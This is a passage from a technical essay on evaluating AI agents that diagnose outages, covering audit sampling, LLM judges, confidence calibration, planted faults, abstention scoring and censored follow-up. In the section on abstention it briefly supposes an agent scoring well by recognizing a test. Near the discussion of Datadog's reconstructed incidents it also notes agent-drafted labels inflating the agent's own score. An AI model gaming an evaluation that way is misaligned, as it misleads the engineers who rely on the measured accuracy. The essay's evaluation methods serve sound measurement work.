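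The agent's stated confidence might separate right from wrong verdicts better. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They sorted the answers into bands by stated confidence, drew a random sample from each band, and weighted each sample's accuracy by the size of its band. The confidence does not have to be calibrated, because it is only used to sort the answers. Since all the right answers were known, the researchers could simulate 5,000 audits and compare each estimate with the true accuracy of 80.5 percent.

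With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points for a proportional split and 2.41 for the best split. A simple random sample would give about 2.8. But when Choi and colleagues took the same number of answers from every band, the error rose to 4.56 points, because too many labels went to bands that contained few answers.

The best split also depends on error rates that nobody knows in advance. Choi and colleagues therefore describe a two-stage audit, with a pilot of ten cases per band to decide where the remaining labels should go. Pooling the two stages would bias the result. Suppose 90 percent of the verdicts in a band are right, and engineers stop if all ten pilot verdicts are right but otherwise audit the whole band. About 35 percent of the time, they stop and report 100 percent accuracy. Otherwise they report 90 percent, so their reports average 93.5 percent. The unbiased method gives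 each pilot case a weight of one and estimates the rest of the band from a fresh random sample. This requires some second-stage audits even in bands where the pilot found no errors.

### Rare missed causes

Choosing cases carefully helps much more when errors are rare and the evaluator has some idea where they are. Suppose ten of the 1,000 verdicts missed a security breach. A simple random audit of 200 verdicts finds two of these errors on average and has an 11 percent chance of finding none. The estimated total number of errors has a standard error of 6.3, which is large for a true total of ten.

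Now suppose that nine of the ten missed breaches are among the 100 outages that followed an unusual login. Engineers audit all 100 of these outages and a random 100 of the other 900, weighting each outage in the second group by nine. The standard error falls to 2.8. A simple random sample would need about 550 audits to reach the same standard error.

The estimate averages 10, the true count, but any single audit can mislead. In eight lotteries out of nine, the sample misses the tenth breach and the estimate is 9. In the ninth, the sample includes that breach and the estimate is 18. When the 100 outages drawn from the 900 include no breach, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in tests of language models. Where sampling covered the failures poorly, weighted estimates fell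 far below the true count, or far above it when one rare failure in the sample accounted for the whole estimate.

One safeguard is to keep the weights from becoming too large. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests where a model tends to fail but also draws some questions from the full range, which caps the weights. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) samples each group separately and gives suspicious cases within it a higher chance of selection, which offers some protection when the suspicion score is unreliable.

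### Checking every positive and some of the negatives

Medical researchers often check everyone who tests positive and a random sample of everyone else. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) did this for rheumatic heart disease, valve damage that follows an untreated throat infection. Nurses in Uganda screened 11,180 schoolchildren with handheld ultrasound. All 522 who screened positive and a random 3,301 of the 10,658 who screened negative had a full heart scan, which a panel of experts read without knowing the screening result. The table leaves out 21 children with other heart conditions.

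| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Screened positive | 98 | 405 |
| Screened negative, in the random sample | 24 | 3,275 |

Among the scanned children, sensitivity is 98/122, or 80.3 percent. But each child in the negative sample represents about 3.2 children, so the 24 missed cases represent about 78, and sensitivity falls to 56 percent. This simple weighting ignores that the researchers sampled older children more heavily. Their estimate, from a model that also used age, sex, weight and school class, was 60.0 percent, with a confidence interval from 46.6 to 73.5.

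They could not make the same correction for individual nurses because nobody had recorded which nurse screened each unscanned child. Evaluators of an agent should therefore save its version, inputs and stated confidence for every verdict, including those not selected in the lottery.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) turns this practice into a plan for validating algorithms that search health records for a disease. Reviewers read the charts of all patients the algorithm flags and a simple random sample of the rest. The plan includes formulas for how many unflagged patients to review to get a confidence interval of a given width. In simulations, unweighted estimates from the reviewed charts overestimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and underestimated specificity by 38. The weighted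 estimates were within half a point of the true values.

The researchers also tested the plan on an algorithm that detects returning breast cancer, using patients whose full charts had already been reviewed. Cancer returned within three years in 108 of 2,503 patients, and the algorithm caught 63 percent of these cases. It missed about 40, among more than 2,300 unflagged patients, so a random sample of 125 unflagged patients would include only about two missed cases. The plan's estimates were typically off by less than one percentage point for overall accuracy but by 13.6 points for sensitivity.

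Tang and colleagues tried to reduce that error by using a pilot sample to direct the remaining reviews toward higher-risk patients. In simulations, this cut the error by about 4 percent when the risk score strongly predicted the missed cases. In the real data, it helped at one of three follow-up lengths. Even a perfect allocation would have reduced the variance by less than a fifth, because the risk score did not separate the missed cases well enough.

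### Adding a cheap grade for every verdict

An LLM judge can grade all 1,000 verdicts at little cost, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it marks 920 as right, and engineers audit a simple random sample of 200.

| | Engineers find it right | Engineers find it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks it right | 170 | 14 | 184 |
| Judge marks it wrong | 4 | 12 | 16 |

In the sample, the judge marked 92 percent right and the engineers 87 percent, so the judge is five points too generous. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this difference from the judge's figure for all 1,000 verdicts, giving 87 percent. A refined version, PPI++, lets the evaluator choose how much weight λ to give the judge:

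estimate = engineers' average in the sample + λ × (judge's average for all verdicts − judge's average in the sample).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Because the sample is random, the two judge averages are equal in expectation, so the part in brackets averages zero. This makes the estimate unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however inaccurate the judge is. A bad judge only adds noise, as the table shows for a judge that flips a coin.

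| Weight on the judge | Standard error, judge above | Standard error, coin-flipping judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 points | 2.38 points |
| Full | 2.09 points | 4.26 points |
| Best | 2.00 points (λ = 0.67) | 2.38 points (λ = 0) |

At the best weight, using the judge reduces the number of audits needed by about 30 percent. In practice, evaluators estimate that weight from the audited cases, which can introduce a slight bias in small samples.

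The augmented estimator extends this idea to lotteries with unequal chances. Let *mᵢ* be a prediction of whether verdict *i* is right, based on the judge's grade and anything else on record. The estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ [*mᵢ* + (*Rᵢ*/π*ᵢ*)(*Yᵢ* − *mᵢ*)].

Every verdict contributes its prediction, and each audited verdict adds a weighted correction. Since *Rᵢ*/π*ᵢ* averages 1, the predictions cancel on average and leave *Yᵢ*. The cancellation fails if the prediction for a verdict depends on that verdict's own audit. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore divides the cases into groups and predicts each group with a model fitted to the others. It recommends random human audits as the default for evaluating agents, because their validity depends on a design the evaluator controls.

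Choi and colleagues reach a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They had eight models grade one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, and the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images, the judge would not have reduced that number in any pairing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 percent of the time, yet using it as the judge would have required four times as many labels as a simple random audit.

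But they used the judge differently, through the Rogan-Gladen correction. It uses human labels to estimate *s*, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *a*, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the judge accepts a share *q* of all answers, the estimated accuracy of the answers is (*q* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*). For the judge in the example, *s* is 170/174 and *a* is 14/26, which again gives 87 percent. But the standard error is about 3.7 points, which is larger than it would be without the judge. The formula doesn't directly use the fact that 174 of the 200 audited verdicts were right, and dividing by *s* − *a*, here 0.44, magnifies every error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples. The result of Choi and colleagues is therefore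 a good reason to avoid the correction when a random audit is available, though it gives little reason to avoid judges altogether.

Judges are less useful for comparing two similar versions of an agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) recommends drawing tasks at random, checking both versions on each one, and applying PPI++ to the difference. The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge favors one version. But when the versions are close, the judge's grades are little help in telling which one did better on a given task. In one comparison, detecting a five-point difference without the judge would have taken 778 audited tasks, more than the benchmark contained, and using the judge did not bring the number within the benchmark's size.

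### Stopping an audit early

Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable when evaluators watch the results come in and stop once the answer looks clear. A 95 percent interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true accuracy if the evaluator computes it once, at a time fixed in advance. If the evaluator recomputes it from all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19 percent. If the evaluator keeps collecting data and recomputing indefinitely, a miss is practically certain. A team that stops at the first interval entirely above its target may be stopping because of such a miss.

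An anytime-valid interval stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler betting against each possible accuracy. To test 95 percent, the gambler starts with $1, which is multiplied by 0.9 after each right verdict and by 2.9 after each wrong one. If the accuracy is 95 percent, the average factor is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. The evaluator can therefore reject 95 percent as soon as the gambler has $20. If the true accuracy is 87 percent, this takes about 64 audits. The interval consists of all the accuracies that the evaluator has not rejected.

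*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with selection probabilities that change as the audit proceeds. LLM judges grade each case as it arrives. A model fitted to earlier audits then estimates how uncertain the human label is, and the system sets the probability of an audit in proportion to that uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum. Because this probability can depend on everything seen so far but not on the unseen label, the weights remain correct, and the method does not need to assume that the judges are unbiased or make independent errors.

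Gao and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, to estimate how often an LLM judge agreed with people. Their method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval ten points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Across their experiments, it needed roughly 10 to 25 percent fewer labels.

Much of the saving came from how the method combines the grades and labels, rather than from which cases people audited. In a simulation that held the rest of the method fixed, the adaptive lottery used only 10.4 percent fewer labels than a lottery with equal chances. The popular approach of sending people the cases on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse than the equal-chance lottery, because judges can disagree about cases that people find easy and all be confident about cases that people find hard.

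The anytime-valid interval lets a team stop at any time, but it is wider than an ordinary interval computed once at the end. In the simulations, with about 2,000 labels, the widths were 5.4 and 3.4 points, respectively. A team that can fix the size of its audit in advance and wait should use the ordinary interval. The method of Gao and colleagues also assumes that the cases come from an unchanging population, so a team that updates its agent partway through would have to restart the audit.

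### Wrong checks and missing checks

Random selection does not correct errors in the reference standard. In the Ugandan study, the expert panel found rheumatic heart disease in 122 of the 3,802 children analyzed, while single experts reading the scans on site found it in 151. Choosing which children to scan differently could not settle which figure is closer to the truth.

Reviewers' errors matter most when what they are counting is rare. Suppose again that ten of 1,000 verdicts missed a security breach, and that engineers recognize all ten but also wrongly report a breach in 2 percent of the other cases. Even if they audited every verdict, they would count about 30 missed breaches. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for such errors when the reviewers' error rates are known, but estimating those rates requires a better reference standard for at least some cases.

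People may also overlook rare errors because they seldom see them. Epping and Caplin (2026) describe this tendency in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In their field experiment, labelers missed fewer rare cases when they received feedback on a balanced mix of examples and gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

An audit also fails when the lottery selects a verdict that nobody can check. Suppose the logs have expired for 40 of the 200 selected outages, and engineers find 140 of the other 160 verdicts right. Accuracy in the sample could be from 70 percent, if all 40 unchecked verdicts were wrong, to 90 percent, if all were right. Replacing the 40 with outages that still have logs would hide the problem, because verdicts on well-recorded outages are probably more accurate. The audit still gives an unbiased estimate of the share of verdicts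 that nobody can check, here about one in five. Evaluators can reduce that share by running the lottery as soon as the agent gives its verdict, so that engineers can save the logs of the selected outages before they expire.

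## Calibrating an agent's stated confidence

An audit might show that 87 percent of an agent's verdicts are right, but an engineer on call needs to know how far to trust a particular verdict. The agent's stated confidence can help if it is calibrated. To check this, an evaluator groups verdicts into bands by stated confidence and draws a calibration curve, which plots the share of correct verdicts in each band against the band's average confidence. Points below the diagonal mean that the agent is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band.

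An agent can have a perfect ECE and still be useless, like the one that gave every outage a 25 percent chance. In an example from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), one agent gives every code submission a 70 percent chance of being correct, while another gives correct submissions 95 percent and incorrect ones 30 percent. If 70 percent of submissions are correct, the first agent has an ECE of 0 and the second 0.125, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.03 against 0.21, where lower is better.

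### How selective checking bends the curve

Each point on the calibration curve is a predictive value, the share of verdicts in one confidence band that are right, so engineers can check more verdicts in one band than in another without distorting the curve. They do distort it if, within a band, they are more likely to check wrong verdicts than right ones. Suppose an agent gives 100 verdicts at 80 percent confidence, and 80 of them are right. Engineers later reopen 15 of the 20 wrong verdicts, because wrong verdicts tend to cause trouble, but only 20 of the 80 right ones. Of the 35 reopened verdicts, 20 are right, or 57 percent, so a perfectly calibrated agent looks badly overconfident.

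Overall, 80% of the verdicts were right, but engineers were only a third as likely to reopen a right verdict as a wrong one, so only about 57% of the reopened verdicts were right. The same checking habits would lower the whole calibration curve, because measured accuracy would fall at every level of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence (and true accuracy) | Accuracy among reopened verdicts |
|---|---|
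| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 95% | 86% |

This matters most for recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. A team that recalibrated on reopened verdicts would lower a well-calibrated 80 percent to 57 percent. If the team lets the agent act alone only above 70 percent, it would then hold back verdicts that were accurate enough to meet that threshold.

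Weighting corrects the calibration curve if the team knows what determined which verdicts were reopened. Suppose customers complained after 22 of the 100 outages. Engineers reopened all 22 verdicts and found 14 wrong, then reopened a random 13 of the other 78 and found 1 wrong. These are the same 35 verdicts as before. Each of the 13 represents six of the 78, so the estimate is 8 + 6 × 12 = 80 right out of 100, which matches the true count.

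Weighting fails if engineers chose those 13 on unrecorded hunches or only reopened verdicts that drew complaints, because the checked verdicts then can't represent the other 78. Without assumptions about the 65 unchecked verdicts, the 20 correct verdicts among the 35 checked show only that accuracy is between 20 and 85 percent, so the agent could be severely overconfident or slightly underconfident. Auditing a random sample within each confidence band, and weighting the results by the chance of selection, avoids this problem.

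### PACE-LM

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to calibrate root-cause verdicts. One language model proposed the cause of a cloud incident, and a separate one, OpenAI's GPT-4, estimated how likely that cause was to be correct. GPT-4 received only the incident description, the proposed cause and about 15 similar past incidents with known causes, drawn from a store of 98,308.

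The confidence estimate combined two scores. GPT-4 first wrote several short analyses of whether the past incidents gave enough evidence to judge this one, and answered yes or no after each. The share of yes answers was the evidence score. It then wrote analyses of the proposed cause and rated the cause for truth, support from past incidents and usefulness to an engineer. The average rating was the root-cause score. The two scores were then converted into a confidence, using the settings that gave the lowest ECE on 2,000 incidents set aside for the purpose.

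On 3,000 further incidents, the ECE for causes proposed by five different set-ups was between 0.053 and 0.084 with the evidence score, compared with 0.156 to 0.219 without it. When past incidents gave little guidance, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones, and the evidence score corrected for this.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The best of the five set-ups proposed a correct cause 43.4 percent of the time, so an estimator that gave each of that set-up's causes 43.4 percent confidence would have had an ECE near zero. The human evaluation is better evidence, and it shows that high-confidence answers were usually good. People compared the causes given 80 to 100 percent confidence with the engineers' own explanations and rated 86 percent of them clearly or very similar. They did not label causes in the other confidence bands, so the rest of the curve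 depends on automatic labels.

GPT-4 produced those labels too. It rated each proposed cause from 1 to 3 for similarity to the engineers' explanation, and the researchers counted an average of at least 2.3 as correct. They chose that cut-off to match a set of human annotations. In the best set-up, GPT-4 therefore proposed the cause, estimated the confidence and graded the answer. If it found the same wrong explanation plausible each time, the answer would be marked correct and the confidence in it would appear justified. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that even a panel of different models can agree for the same wrong reason.

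### What has changed since 2023

Agents have become much better at finding faults. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 90 cases from public collections, most with deliberately planted faults. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, working through the company's coding agent Codex, named the faulty component first in 87 percent of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the 43.4 percent in PACE-LM, because naming a component is easier than explaining a failure.

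An agent's calibration can improve because it becomes more accurate, even if it gets no better at recognizing its own errors. An agent that always reports 95 percent confidence is severely overconfident if it is right 43 percent of the time, but only slightly overconfident if it is right 87 percent of the time. Its stated confidence doesn't help an engineer decide which verdicts to doubt in either case. Because calibration depends on accuracy, a calibration curve measured on one model may be badly wrong for its successor.

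Some diagnostic systems report nearly the same confidence for every case. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), language models diagnosed faults in wireless networks, and 71 percent of their stated confidences were exactly 0.95. Using stated confidence to identify diagnoses that needed review gave an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. The researchers also computed a score from the validity of the cited evidence and the agreement between runs and between models. This score varied much more from case to case, but it did not predict which diagnoses were correct.

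*Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), apparently using the same 104 cases, found that accuracy did rise with a similar score. Because the cases were so few and the weights were set by hand, neither result settles whether such scores work. *ARGUS* (2026) diagnoses incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It also dropped the model's stated confidence, because it varied between runs of the same scenario. It instead assigns a label based on whether the agent's tools worked and whether several sources agreed. Engineers would still have to compare such labels with outcomes before treating "high" as a particular probability.

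Agents doing other kinds of work are overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded on only 22 percent of tasks. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. Estimates made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. The agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking, but needed recalibration before being used as a probability.

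An agent's tools may also affect how overconfident it is. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 without web search to 0.95 after it was trained to search. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the average fell from 0.97 to 0.87 after the model was trained to run code. Xuan and colleagues conclude that noisy evidence inflates confidence and that firm feedback from running code restrains it. The two comparisons differ in subject as well as tool, so this is only suggestive. If it holds for outages, an agent that only reads logs should be more overconfident than one that can rerun a failed test.

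### Training an agent to report its confidence

Developers can now train calibration directly, which the PACE-LM researchers could not do because they had no access to the models' weights. The simplest reward gives 1 point for a right answer, then subtracts the Brier loss. With this reward, a right answer given at zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer given at zero confidence, so the agent has a weak incentive to be right. Xuan and colleagues instead tried

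reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂*q*²

where *q* is the stated confidence. Every right answer now earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. Across their experiments, training for calibration cut ECE by up to 68 percent. AUC, which does not improve if an agent merely lowers all its confidences, also rose by up to 17 percent.

This reward is proper only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. An agent that believes it has a chance *p* of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting *p*β₁/(*p*β₁ + (1 − *p*)β₂). If β₁ is twice β₂ and *p* is 70 percent, the best report is 82 percent.

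An agent rewarded with a proper scoring rule still needs representative training cases. If it were trained on the reopened verdicts in the earlier example, it would learn to report 57 percent confidence where it is right 80 percent of the time.

What the agent learns may also be limited. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that agents trained in text-based games got better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. An outage agent with the same limitation might know that database failures are hard for it, but if it gave two conflicting verdicts on one database failure, it could not tell an engineer which to believe.

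### Planted faults

Evaluators can avoid waiting for confirmation by using cases whose cause they already know. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something in a test system, for example by cutting a service's network connection, and record what they did. That record is an unusually reliable label for what was broken, but planted outages may differ from natural ones, as may errors inserted into agent logs.

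*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a deliberately crude program that counts alerts and names the service with the most as the cause. On 7 of 11 datasets, the program ranked the correct service first more often than a published method did. Six of those wins were against the same method, which uses only numerical measurements, so they may be due as much to that method as to the datasets. The paper also examined the symptoms in 737 cases where faults had been planted.

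| Where the symptoms were marked | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the service with the planted fault | 68% |
| In no service | 18% |
| More strongly in other services | 14% |

In real outages, the loudest alerts often come from services that depend on the broken one, and only the last row of the table resembles this situation. Fang and colleagues then injected 9,152 faults into a larger system and kept the 1,430 that measurably affected users. Eleven published methods ranked the faulty service first in 21 percent of these cases on average, and the best method did so in 37 percent.

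Careful selection can also make test cases differ from live ones. Bi and colleagues screened 542 public cases before choosing their 90, and only 348 passed. They rejected 69 because the system was not running cleanly before the fault. That makes sense for a fair comparison of methods, but live systems often have several minor problems when an outage starts. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) simplified further in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, giving agents ready-made alerts and a hand-built map of the system to study the agents' reasoning alone.

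An agent can also name the planted fault without understanding the failure. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced each planted fault forward to its symptoms so they could grade the agent's explanation as well as its answer. Eleven leading models named at least one correct service in 76.0 percent of cases, but connected it to the symptoms by a verified path in only 61.5 percent. Answers without such a path may depend on clues that live outages lack.

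Results may not even carry over from one set of planted faults to another. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) repeated 18 comparisons between methods on a second collection of faults in the same three applications, and 6 reversed. Most of the reversals involved one method, which reacted to a disk measurement missing from the first collection.

### Datadog's reconstructed incidents

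Datadog builds its test cases from real incidents. In Barton's account, each case pairs a root cause with a snapshot of the signals available at the time, and the agent under test sees only the snapshot. The noise Datadog chose to keep comes from components that were unrelated to the failure but belong to the same team or platform, or have similar names.

Engineers first wrote the root causes by hand, which was too slow. Now the agent gathers related signals and turns a customer's vague comment, such as "it was slow", into a statement about the response time of a particular service. Then it drafts the chain of causes from the alert to the root cause. People review the drafts, but they have become less involved as they have come to trust the process. The time to validate each label fell by more than 95 percent in a week.

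Any mistake that the agent repeats in a label and that reviewers miss raises its score. Suppose the agent misdiagnoses 20 of 100 incidents and repeats 8 of those mistakes when it drafts the labels, and reviewers catch 2. The remaining 6 wrong verdicts match wrong labels, so the agent scores 86 percent instead of 80. It probably repeats the mistakes it is most confident about, which would distort the calibration curve most at high confidence, where a team is most likely to let the agent act alone.

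Customers' comments offer some protection because they come from outside the agent. Datadog's comparisons with human judges help too, but a judge who reads a plausible draft first may accept it. It would be safer to have engineers diagnose a random sample of incidents from the telemetry before they see the draft.

Datadog also mines negative feedback for the hardest cases. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but wrong verdicts become test cases more often than right ones, as in the reopened sample. A calibration curve drawn from these cases would make the agent look more overconfident than it is.

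### Carrying calibration over to live incidents

An evaluator can apply a calibration curve from known cases to live ones if, at each level of stated confidence, the same share of verdicts is right in both. The known cases can be easier overall, as long as the agent's confidence is correspondingly higher on them.

Suppose the agent gives a set of verdicts at 80 percent confidence. It is right on 90 percent of clean outages, where one service is obviously broken, and on 60 percent of messy ones. If nine in ten planted cases are clean, its accuracy on them is 87 percent and it looks underconfident. If only four in ten live outages are clean, its live accuracy is 72 percent and it is overconfident. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting the planted cases to match the live mix. That requires a way to tell clean outages from messy ones, enough planted messy cases, and planted cases that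 are as hard as live ones of the same kind.

Weighting the reconstructed incidents cannot account for the unsolved ones, because engineers can label only the incidents they solve. Suppose they solve three-quarters of the outages in the 80 percent confidence band, and the agent is right on 80 percent of the solved ones. The agent looks perfectly calibrated in that band, but if it is right on only 40 percent of the unsolved outages, its real accuracy is 70 percent. The solved cases alone are consistent with any accuracy from 60 to 85 percent.

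Auditing a small random sample of live verdicts is the best way to test whether the calibration curve holds for them. With 100 audited verdicts at about 80 percent stated confidence, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large gap between stated confidence and accuracy, but not a gap of a few points.

### Scoring "cause undetermined"

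Sometimes the most useful verdict an agent can give is that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, an agent should always guess. If accuracy is calculated only on the answers given, an agent can score well by answering almost nothing, as *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) points out.

The evaluator can instead give each result a value. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), an agent should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

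(value of abstaining − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a right answer − value of a wrong answer).

Suppose a right verdict saves engineers 40 minutes, a wrong one wastes 60, and an abstention does neither. The threshold for giving a verdict is then 60/(40 + 60), or 60 percent. Now suppose an agent faces 100 outages. It is certain to be right on 10, has an 80 percent chance of being right on 50, and has a 40 percent chance on the other 40. The table gives the expected results of three policies.

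| Policy | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 66 | 34 | 66% | 600 |
| Answer above 60% | 50 | 10 | 83% | 1,400 |
| Answer only when certain | 10 | 0 | 100% | 400 |

Scoring by the number of correct answers favors the first policy, and scoring by accuracy on answered cases favors the last. Only scoring by minutes saved favors the policy that helps engineers most. The agent needs reasonably calibrated confidence to follow that policy, because an agent that reports 95 percent confidence in every answer will never abstain.

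A proper score requires a probability, which an agent doesn't give when it abstains. The evaluator can fill in the probability the team would have used without the agent. For example, if recent changes cause 31 percent of a company's outages, an agent that abstains on whether a change caused an outage gets the Brier score for a report of 31 percent. Abstaining doesn't increase the expected loss of an agent with no better information, but an agent that believes the chance is 90 percent adds (0.90 − 0.31)², or about 0.35, to its expected loss if it abstains.

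"Cause undetermined" can also mean that nobody could identify the cause from the surviving evidence. Evaluators can test that claim by giving engineers the same evidence and seeing whether they find the cause. They can also take a planted fault, delete the telemetry that reveals it, and see whether the agent abstains. Bi and colleagues excluded 56 cases because neither a language model nor an automatic check found any sign of the fault in the data. Such cases would make a good test of abstention. An agent that confidently named the planted cause in many of them would have had to find evidence that both checks missed, make lucky guesses, or recognize the test.

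## Scoring verdicts whose outcomes are still pending

Evaluators know the correct diagnosis of a planted fault in advance, but evidence that a live verdict was wrong may take weeks to appear. For example, anyone who graded the Mendral agent's broken-import diagnosis in its first week would have found no evidence that it was wrong.

A team may overturn a verdict because the outage returns or an engineer finds another cause, but often no comparable event shows that a verdict was right. If nobody has overturned a verdict after a month, the evaluator knows only that it has lasted a month and could still be overturned. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that follow-up ends before the event is observed. The methods for handling it are called survival analysis because they are often used in medical studies where some patients are still alive at the end.

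### What to do with 90 pending verdicts

Suppose engineers overturn 20 percent of an agent's verdicts within 90 days, at an even pace. Of the evaluator's 200 verdicts, half have 90 days of follow-up and the other half have only 45.

| | Overturned by day 45 | Overturned on days 46 to 90 | Standing when follow-up ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed for 90 days | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Followed for 45 days | 10 | not yet known | 90 |

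Excluding the 90 pending verdicts, engineers overturned 30 of 110, or 27.3 percent. This rate is too high because a recent verdict is counted only if engineers have already overturned it. Counting the pending verdicts as right gives 30 of 200, or 15 percent, which is too low.

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting recovers the correct figure. Like the weighting in a random audit, it divides one by a probability, in this case the chance that follow-up lasted long enough to see the case's outcome. The evaluator followed all 200 verdicts for the first 45 days, so the 20 early refutations count once each. Only half of the remaining 180 verdicts had follow-up after that, so the 10 later refutations and the 80 surviving verdicts count twice each. The estimate is (20 + 2 × 10)/200, or 20 percent.

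The Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard tool of survival analysis, gives the same answer by multiplying the chances of surviving each period. In the first 45 days, 180 of 200 verdicts survived, or 90 percent. Of the 90 the evaluator was still following, 80 survived the next 45 days, or 88.9 percent. The product is 80 percent, so an estimated 20 percent were overturned within 90 days. A pending verdict counts in the calculation until the evaluator stops following it.

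The treatment of pending verdicts also changes which forecasts score well. Suppose a forecaster gives every verdict the same chance of being overturned within 90 days. The table shows the average Brier loss, with the lowest figure in each column in bold.

| Forecast | Pending verdicts left out | Pending verdicts counted as right | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.213 | **0.128** | 0.163 |
| 20% (the truth) | 0.204 | 0.130 | **0.160** |
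| 27.3% | **0.198** | 0.143 | 0.165 |

Tuning an agent on resolved cases alone would therefore make it overestimate how often refutations occur. Waiting for the outcomes of recent verdicts would fix the problem for this batch, but an agent in daily use keeps producing new verdicts whose outcomes are still pending.

### Two scores that use pending verdicts

Let *F*(*t*) be the forecast chance that engineers overturn a verdict by day *t*, and let *f*(*t*) be the forecast chance per day at that time. The censored logarithmic score is

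−ln *f*(*t*) if engineers overturn the verdict on day *t*;

−ln(1 − *F*(*c*)) if it is still standing when follow-up ends on day *c*.

A forecast that a verdict has a 20 percent chance of being overturned within 90 days, spread evenly, assigns 0.22 percent to each day. Its loss is 6.11 for each overturned verdict, 0.11 for each verdict still standing at day 45, and 0.22 for each one still standing at day 90. The true forecast of 20 percent has an average loss of 1.053 over the 200 verdicts, which is lower than the 1.063 for a forecast of 27.3 percent, also spread evenly.

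Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score is proper. For a fixed cut-off *c*, the possible observations are a refutation on some day before *c* or a verdict still standing at *c*. The forecast gives each of these a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1, so this is an ordinary logarithmic score on a shorter list of outcomes. Because the true probabilities have the best expected score at every cut-off, they also have the best expected score averaged over cut-offs. This last step requires conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, the length of follow-up is unrelated to when a refutation would come.

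An agent often gives only one number, such as a 10 percent chance that engineers will overturn the verdict within 90 days. The weighted Brier score can grade that number directly. Let τ be the horizon, here 90 days, and let *G*(*t*) be the chance that follow-up lasts at least *t* days. The loss is

(1 − *F*(τ))²/*G*(*t*) if engineers overturn the verdict on day *t*, no later than τ;

*F*(τ)²/*G*(τ) if it is still standing at τ and the evaluator is still following it;

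0 if follow-up ended earlier with the verdict standing.

The probability that the evaluator sees a refutation on day *t* is the true probability of a refutation that day multiplied by *G*(*t*), so dividing by *G*(*t*) leaves the expected loss the same as with complete follow-up. This too requires conditional independence. It also requires a correct value of *G* for each case, and *G* must be above zero up to the horizon.

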